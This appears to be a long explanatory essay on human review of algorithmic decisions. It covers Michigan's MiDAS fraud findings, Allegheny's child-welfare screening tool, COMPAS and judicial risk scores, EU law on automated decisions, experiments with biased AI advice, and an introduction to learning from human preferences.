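About 9,900 of the fraud findings that investigators handled were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter. In another 15%, it reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision.

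So most of these mistakes did not come from inattention. An investigator who accepted averaging as proof could study the roofer's file carefully and still find him guilty. The records may also have been incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes documents, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that pointed to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data. A person who checks the software's conclusion against the same faulty data will often agree with it.

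### The American remedy

In October 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor told every state that software may not decide who has committed benefit fraud. In *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), the department reasoned that when facts conflict, agency staff must judge whether someone is credible and what they intended. Staff must also verify a computer match independently, tell the claimant what the conflicting information is and give the claimant a chance to rebut it. In later answers to states, the department added that staff must try to confirm weekly earnings with the employer, even if the employer supplied the original wage record.

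Michigan changed its law in December 2016. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* summarises the bill as barring the agency from punishing anyone over a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person there has examined evidence of an intentional violation. But the law is less specific than the federal guidance about what that person should examine, and an investigator could examine bad evidence and believe it.

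Australia's welfare agency made much the same mistake with averages. From 2016, its scheme, later known as Robodebt, spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights and sent them letters about supposed debts, which they had to disprove. Previously, staff had looked into income mismatches themselves and could ask employers for the real figures. Charette reported in 2018 that more than a fifth of the letters were mistaken or greatly overstated the debt. In 2023, a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

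These cases show the harm of unreviewed automation more clearly than the benefit of review. To measure that benefit, researchers need to know which of a machine's outputs were wrong and what people did with them. A software fault in Pennsylvania made this possible.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each family, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate the risk to the children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when the tool showed wrong scores.

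One of the tool's two models estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home after an investigation, and the other estimates the chance that someone will call about the child again. Each estimate becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

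Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could look as if it had none. The correct scores could be recovered later, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare them with the scores workers saw. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

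The workers saw the score but not the inputs behind it. When the score was wrong, they could still compare it with the call they had heard and with the county's records, where the family's history was still correct.

#### How far workers departed from the scores

Workers often caught high-risk families whom the tool had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They screened in cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

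Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory. Among the cases that should not have had that label, they sent investigators to 57% of the families and rejected the other 43%, so they did not simply rubber-stamp the tool's labels. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

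The gap between 66% and 57% is also small by the break-even condition. If one mandatory label in ten was wrong, workers rejected 43% of the wrong labels and about 33% of the right ones. That is a ratio of 1.3, and they would need a ratio above 9 to improve on the labels. This isn't a fair test of the workers, though, because the county never meant them to follow the score every time, and a family with a correctly high score might not need an investigation for reasons that the tool leaves out, such as a recent visit. We can therefore learn little from counting overrides unless we know which decisions were right.

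After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had found families who needed help. But the figures cover only families the workers chose to investigate, so the problem of selective labels applies here too.

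#### What the result depends on

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an accident because deliberately planting wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse would be unethical. This makes the study realistic, but they could not vary one condition at a time. They think access to the original records was a key reason for the result. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study cannot show whether people hired later would do as well, which is the worry Bainbridge raised about operators who have never run the plant by hand.

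The screen did not explain its results. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted a zero that should have been a five, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

Workers could correct these decisions without noticing a fault in the tool. A worker who sees years of serious trouble in a file may screen the family in without giving the score much thought. The scores still influenced workers' decisions. The overall share of cases screened in stayed at about 45%, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Workers seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence and had enough independent information to make up for its worst mistakes.

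### European law from 1978 to the AI Act

European lawmakers worried about automated decisions long before MiDAS. France's data-protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on an automated profile of them. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law did not describe how a reviewer should do the job.

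The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to all its member states. It gave people the right not to face an important decision based solely on automated processing that evaluates, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, with safeguards such as a chance for people to give their point of view.

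#### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

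Suppose the bank's software refuses the woman with the misread payslip, and the bank relies on the contract exception. She can ask for a person to look at her case. That person will have her complaint and perhaps a fresh copy of the payslip, which makes the error much easier to find than in a routine check of 200 files. But if she doesn't know about the mistake or her rights, it's possible that nobody will look.

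The word "solely" also leaves a gap. If an employee's click is enough to take a decision outside Article 22, the bank can avoid the rule by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. Europe's data-protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidance adopted in 2018, which said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having an officer who nearly always follows the score may therefore not keep the process outside Article 22.

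Human reviewers may be passive. Charette describes an automated system for rating the disabilities of American military veterans, which set benefits well above what human raters would have approved. Staff later overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings.

#### AI Act Article 14

The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses under the Act include credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

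Article 14 is much more specific than the earlier laws about what a reviewer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

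Article 14's clause on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, which may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A developer could provide a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and an override button, and still not know whether reviewers use the button when they should.

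These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that July and delayed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including credit scoring and hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws regulate.

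### The case against requiring a reviewer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such laws are based on a false assumption about what people can do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared the evidence with their assumption that people will notice and correct an algorithm's errors and unfairness. Research suggests that people often follow bad advice, override good advice and add biases of their own.

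If Green is right, requiring a human reviewer can make things worse. An agency can use the promise of a human check to justify a system it should never have bought, and when the system causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who approved the output. Green would require an agency to show why an algorithm is suitable before adopting it, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the case and reject it.

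The Allegheny study is good evidence against the strongest form of Green's first claim, because ordinary workers under real pressure made up for many wrong scores. His second claim fits Michigan well. After August 2015, the agency kept MiDAS and added staff to the process. According to the claimants in the lawsuit, those staff exercised no more discretion than the software had. If that is true, the staff were approving much the same decisions the software had made before.

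Crootof and colleagues are less opposed to human reviewers than Green, but they criticise the way lawmakers add them. A policymaker sees that an algorithm does something badly, assumes that people do it well and adds a person to the process. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname for lists like Fitts's. The combination of person and algorithm has problems that neither had alone, such as automation bias and fading skills. They give the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate.

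They advise deciding first which of their nine reasons for including a person applies, because different reasons call for different arrangements. An investigator who is supposed to catch wage errors in Michigan needs weekly pay records and time to call employers. Someone who is supposed to treat a claimant with dignity has to listen to him, and might have no access to the payroll. A law that requires only "human review" could produce either job, or one that serves neither purpose.

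### Authority, time, information and testing

People who defend human oversight mostly accept these criticisms and reply that lawmakers should specify better conditions for it. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer needs to understand enough to notice when something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. If she is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so, the organisation has only an illusion of control.

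Reviewers can have authority to overrule a system even if they need approval to use it. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory screen-in, yet about a third of mandatory screen-ins did not go to investigation. How much an approval step discourages reviewers probably depends on whether supervisors ever approve overrides.

Time is harder to secure, because agencies often buy automation to save staff costs, as Michigan did. Checking every flag properly, with calls to employers and claimants, would have used up much of the saving. Agencies could instead point reviewers to the part of a file that is likely to be wrong. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, where experienced staff can check a caseworker's decision before the state pays out.

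The simulation compared a risk model, which ranks whole cases and leaves the reviewer to search each one for mistakes, with a language model that would flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage entry that doesn't match the pay stub. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a case and fixes the errors there half the time, but takes five minutes to check a flag and fixes a real error 80% of the time. He also assumed that 80% of flags are real and that a fifth of the places searched without flags contain an error. Under these assumptions, a reviewer corrects nearly eight errors an hour with flags and about 0.6 without them.

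In the full simulation, review with risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review with both risk scores and flags. Much of that difference comes from the assumed rates, which nobody has yet tested in a benefits office. The flags would also miss income that an applicant never mentioned, because the file would contain no contradiction to flag. And reviewers may stop looking beyond the flags, as radiologists sometimes did when the software marked nothing.

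More time would not have helped a Michigan investigator who had only a quarterly total. Allegheny's workers did better largely because they had information that the fault had not affected. It is therefore useful for an agency to ask whether its reviewers can consult a source that is independent of the system. Sometimes that source is another person. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on a reviewer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by the decisions. The Michigan reversals that followed a conversation with the claimant fit this view, as does the Allegheny fault, which workers could get around in individual cases but only technical staff could repair.

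Even a reviewer with all of these advantages may miss errors, so an agency has to test the software and the staff together. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether somebody holds the job. Before launch, Michigan's agency could have run the software on a few hundred old claims for which it already had weekly payslips. It could then have given the flagged claims to investigators, without the payslips, and counted how many false accusations they cleared and how many real frauds they missed. If they had repeatedly found people like the roofer guilty, the agency would have known to replace its wage check before adding investigators.

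## From 2016: asking people to correct biased algorithms

A test like that would have shown Michigan's agency how many false accusations its investigators cleared, but not whether they cleared them equally often for different groups of people. In 2016, a dispute over software in American courts drew attention to that distinction. A program can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make very different mistakes about them, so a reviewer who catches errors doesn't necessarily correct bias.

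### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most people who entered the jail answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and searched court and jail records for new offences over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) counts any score above 4 as a flag, because the program labels those scores "medium" or "high" risk:

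| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom a system flags as having it. Here it was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48% of those who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

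The developer, Northpointe, which later became Equivant, denied that this showed racial bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the error rates don't account for how often each group reoffends. The company instead compared how often flagged defendants in each group reoffended. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants did, so a judge could read a flag in nearly the same way for both groups.

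Both sides could be right because they divided the same mistakes by different totals. ProPublica divided the wrongly flagged people by everyone who did not reoffend, while the company's measure divides them by everyone with a flag. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool usually cannot make both figures equal. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups, and 60% of its flags are right in each:

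| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged, will reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged, will not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The tool performs identically in both groups by the company's measure, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a flag. In general, let r be the share of a group who reoffend, s the share of those people whom the tool flags, and v the share of its flags that are right. For every 100 people, the tool correctly flags 100sr. Its wrong flags number 100sr(1 − v)/v, and dividing them by the 100(1 − r) people who do not reoffend gives

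false positive rate = s × r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v

If s and v are the same in both groups and some flags are wrong, the group with the higher r must have the higher false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked on the study of wrong scores at Allegheny's hotline, published this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had made an error in assembling the records, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. It has a larger effect on the 63% and 59% in the company's defence.

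The algebra explains the gap but doesn't show that the scores were fair. Judges have reason to want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who would never reoffend has reason to care how likely they are to be flagged.

### Bias that accuracy does not remove

Gaps in error rates tend to shrink as predictions improve, and a tool that made no errors would have no gap. If the tool in the example caught 90% of reoffenders, and 90% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, it would wrongly flag 5 of the 50 harmless people in group A and 3 of the 70 in group B. The false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, so the gap would fall from 23 percentage points to about 6.

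Other biased outputs fit the data. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. A program that predicts arrests perfectly will flag 20 of every 100 people in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) raise the same concern about a defendant's prior convictions, which may reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as crime.

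The bank's refusals of people from the immigrant community are biased in this way too. A better model of the bank's old decisions would reproduce these refusals more faithfully. To correct the bias, the loan officer needs a standard that the model was not trained to meet, and she has to apply it consistently. She doesn't have to predict better than the model, so of the jobs people do in the loop, correcting bias depends least on their being more accurate than the machine.

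People may object to acting on a prediction based on age even if it is accurate. Young defendants reoffend more often, so risk tools give them higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for their actions.

### How overrides change a gap

Even when every override corrects a real mistake, the gap between groups can grow. Take 100 harmless people in each of two groups. The tool wrongly flags 40 in the first group and 20 in the second, and a reviewer reverses some of those flags:

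| Reviewer's reversals | Still flagged, first group | Still flagged, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Ten in the first group | 30 | 20 | 10 points |
| Ten in the second group | 40 | 10 | 30 points |
| Five in each group | 35 | 15 | 20 points |
| Half of the flags in each group | 20 | 10 | 10 points |

The three reviewers who reverse ten flags improve accuracy by the same amount, but one halves the gap, another widens it by half, and the third leaves it unchanged. Counting only the errors they caught would not show this difference.

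If the reviewer clears a share d₁ of the wrong flags in the first group and d₂ in the second, the gap widens when 20d₂ is larger than 40d₁, that is, when d₂ is more than twice d₁. She can therefore favour the second group somewhat and still narrow the gap, because the first group has more wrong flags to clear. The ratio between the groups falls only if she clears a larger share in the first group. If she clears half of the wrong flags in each, a harmless person in the first group is still twice as likely to remain flagged.

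She could also make the two rates equal by wrongly flagging 20 more people in the second group, but nobody in the first group would be better off.

### Judges and hotline workers

#### Virginia

In 2002, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for some people convicted of non-violent felonies. To keep more of them out of prison, the state set a cutoff that picked out roughly the 25% with the lowest scores. The sentencing forms for this group had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment. Judges could ignore it, and more than half of the people with the recommendation did not get the alternative.

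Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the box mattered by comparing people just below the cutoff with otherwise similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the effect on groups, they compared how sentences changed after 2002 with how they changed for offences that had no score.

They found no evidence that racial gaps in sentencing changed statewide, but could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to white ones. The gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

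Judges resisted the tool's recommendations for young defendants, whose chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. They made a large correction for age but no comparable one for race. A likely reason is that a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves leniency can act on that view in a single case, without statistics about other defendants, but to correct a racial gap she would have to know whose score was too high.

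In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had aims other than the tool's. In the abstract, they report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

#### Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Until June 2011, judges could see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but the state did not tell them what to do with that information. A new law then recommended that they not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The Intercept (2020) describes Kentucky as one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial.

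The change allowed Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She compared how bail decisions changed after the law in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases, which came with no such recommendation. Across about 142,000 cases, the recommendation made release without money bail 17.5 percentage points more likely for white defendants, but only 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were granted release without money bail at similar rates.

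Most of the difference did not come from judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law in their own way, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had followed the recommendation less often with everybody. An invented example shows how that can happen:

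| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 100 | 60% of each group |
| Judge B | 100 | 900 | 40% of each group |
| Both judges together | 58% released | 42% released | |

Neither judge makes any distinction by race, but the county has a gap of 16 percentage points.

Kentucky's judges are elected, and a recommendation takes some of the blame off them if a person they release commits a crime. Albright suggests that judges may have felt less protected from blame in racially mixed places. Other differences between judges or counties, such as experience or local crime, could also explain the pattern.

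In a later version, Albright (2025) estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from judges who began to look at the levels. The estimated increase in lenient bail for cases near the cutoff is now between 30 and 40%, down from 50%. The outline of the later version has no section on race, so the racial comparison comes from the 2024 version.

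#### Allegheny County

The clearest evidence that reviewers can reduce a racial gap comes from the Allegheny child-welfare hotline. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children whose cases went to investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county.

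Workers told the researchers that they looked at each family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better, because some families they screened out may have needed help, and the paper's results on accuracy were mixed. The paper also compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, which the county never allowed.

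#### Why the results differ

Albright's figures allow much the same comparison between the tool's recommendations and people's final decisions:

| | Racial gap if people had always followed the tool | Racial gap in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, cases investigated | 20 points | 9 points |
| Kentucky, release without money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |

The final gaps are about the same size, although they concern different decisions. Allegheny's workers narrowed their tool's large gap, while Kentucky's judges widened the small gap in the recommendations they received. The same reviewing habits could therefore reduce bias with one tool and add it with another. As developers make their tools fairer, overrides can remove less bias and add more.

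Virginia's result looks different partly because Stevenson and Doleac compared judges who had a tool with judges who had none. Virginia judges were already sentencing Black and white defendants differently, so a tool with unequal scores did not have to widen the overall gap. The Allegheny figures compare workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, so they cannot show whether the county's gap would have been smaller if it had never bought a tool.

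The reviewers' working conditions also differed. Hotline workers heard the call and could open the family's records, whereas a Kentucky judge decided on bail within minutes. Information seems to matter. In the bail study where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

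### Experiments with biased advice

Experiments can give two reviewers the same case but different advice, which real courts and hotlines cannot do. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green, the critic of oversight laws, and Yiling Chen asked people online to estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. Some people saw a risk score and others did not. The score raised estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. People who saw the score also predicted less accurately than the score alone.

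As a remedy, Chen later worked on showing people the advice only when it seemed likely to help. In an experiment with 1,096 people in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023), participants first made their own estimates, and a second program then decided whether to show them the risk score. Their predictions became more accurate, and their false positive rate was 23%, compared with 53% for people without advice. But they also missed 51% of the defendants who did break the terms, compared with 36% for people without advice, so part of the fall in false positives came from rating fewer people as risky. A study of overrides can similarly overstate their benefit if it counts only the wrong flags that reviewers removed.

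Online volunteers may care less about fairness than professionals do, or know less about the work. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

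Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still affected the decisions. So in this experiment, changing the advice did more to reduce bias than asking professionals to watch for it. In interviews, participants said that they had put their company's interests before fairness. Reviewers in Virginia also corrected the tool towards their own aims, and such aims don't necessarily include an equal outcome.

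In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job from equally qualified men of different races. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When simulated AI advice favoured one race, participants favoured the same race, up to about 90% of the time when the advice was severely biased.

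The candidates' equal qualifications may explain why so few people resisted. Choosing the recommended man was never a mistake in itself, and the bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job, which suggests that a reminder can help, although much of the effect remained.

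#### Teachers and harsh marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that tested whether the direction of an error matters. Each teacher looked at a pupil's answers with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had. The mark was too low for some teachers, whose pupil's work deserved 8, and too high for others, whose pupil's work deserved 2. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out.

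When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an AI system. The raw difference was about 14%, and it rose to 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the teachers' age, subject and region. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

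The paper's "grading fairness gap" is this distance between one mark and the right one. It does not compare groups of pupils, so it is evidence about catching errors more than correcting bias. But if a marking program were too harsh on one group and too generous to another, teachers might correct less of the harshness than they would in a human colleague's marks.

Another trial, registered as *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), tests group bias directly. Teachers mark identical work with randomly assigned pupil names, and the main outcomes include the difference in marks between names. The intervention's registered end date is 10 July 2026.

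#### Bias that stays with the reviewer

People can also keep an AI system's bias after they stop using the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI system gave wrong advice on one type of image, and volunteers who had its help made mistakes on that type while getting nearly all the others right. They kept making the same kind of mistake when they later worked without it.

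The images had nothing to do with social groups, so the experiment does not show that people pick up racial prejudice this way. But it suggests a problem for data feedback, because a reviewer who has absorbed the model's systematic mistakes will repeat them in her labels. Engineers who treat those labels as an independent check will then find that she and the model agree. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning made people less likely to take on the bias. Of those warned, 93% said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the advice, compared with 82% of the others.

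### Patterns across cases

A reviewer has to notice a gap before she can correct it, which is hard to do from a few cases. Suppose she reviews 20 harmless people from each of two groups, and the tool flags them at the rates ProPublica found for COMPAS. She can expect about 9 flags in one group and 5 in the other, but even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a difference of four or more about a quarter of the time. With 200 people from each group, the expected counts are 90 and 46, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

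Even this requires her to know who is harmless, and nobody knows that on the day of the decision. ProPublica needed records from the following two years to find out.

A judge who knows about the gap still doesn't know which flags to reverse. By ProPublica's counts, 63% of the flagged Black defendants did reoffend. If she knew only that the false positive rate was too high and released some of them at random, most of the people she released would go on to reoffend. She needs something in the file that distinguishes one flagged person from another, such as a conviction recorded in error. Without it, she can narrow the gap only by applying a different cutoff to one group, a policy choice that a single reviewer usually has no authority to make.

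An audit of aggregate results is better suited to finding the pattern. ProPublica's analysis of 7,214 people was an audit of this kind, and the reporters did not have to judge whether any particular defendant deserved his score. But the analysis depended on good records, and the reporters estimated that they had matched about 4% of people to the wrong criminal history. Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, and somebody has to choose between measures of fairness that can conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

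Selective labels are harder to deal with, because nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull addressed this problem in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release far more people than others, so the records of lenient judges help show how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from unequal treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct, and the rest from differences in risk. They audited judges rather than software, but a court could use the same method on judges who have a risk tool.

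Changing the tool may not close a gap that people have found. In 2013, Virginia replaced its risk score with one that left out social and economic facts such as employment. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed afterwards.

An audit of the software alone can also miss most of the problem. Someone who checked only Kentucky's recommendations would have predicted about a third of the racial gap that the judges' decisions produced. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers correct the model's bias should compare approval rates between groups in both the model's recommendations and the final decisions. It should also break down the final decisions by officer and branch. Otherwise, it could train every officer on prejudice when the gap comes from one branch that rarely follows the model's recommendations to approve.

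## From 2017: human feedback in the training of language models

A loan officer can correct a misread income because the right figure is on the payslip. If the bank also uses a language model to write letters telling applicants why it refused them, the officer has no single right answer to copy, because thousands of different letters would be acceptable. She can usually tell which of two drafts is better, even though she may struggle to write a good letter herself and may not score drafts out of ten consistently from one day to the next.

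Since 2017, choosing between two drafts has become a standard kind of data feedback. Natarajan and colleagues describe the person in older systems as a labelling "oracle" who supplied the answers. Someone who compares two drafts can know less than someone who has to supply the answer, because people often recognise good work that they could not produce.

### How a choice becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the bank's letters, it would work like this:

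1. The language model writes two letters about the same refusal, A and B. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. The officer reads both and marks the one she prefers.
3. After thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives any letter a single number, called its reward.
4. The language model writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of letter more likely.

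The officer takes no part in the last step. Training may need far more scores than people have time to give, so the reward model provides them instead.

To fit the reward model, engineers assume that the chance of someone preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, the difference is 1 and the chance is 73%. The engineers then compare that prediction with what the officer chose. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her actual choice:

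| Difference in reward | Chance that she prefers A | Loss if she chose A | Loss if she chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss. If 73 of 100 officers choose A, the loss is smallest when the difference in reward is about 1. The reward therefore depends on how often people choose A, not on how strongly they prefer it. A slight preference that everyone shares produces a bigger difference than a strong preference that only 73% share.

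The last step also needs a brake. The reward model has learned from ordinary letters, so a very strange one may get a high score by accident. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty, and train the language model to maximise

reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

where β is a number they choose. If β is 0.1 and training has made a letter ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is about 0.23.

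### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. Training matched or beat the usual method on some games, but on Qbert the program never got past the first level. These results are rough because each one that used real human feedback comes from a single run.

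In the best-known demonstration, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices. The researchers made these themselves in under an hour, without needing to know how to move the robot's joints. Programs sometimes learned more from people's choices than from a game's points. In a racing game, for example, people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, so the program had something to learn from before it could overtake.

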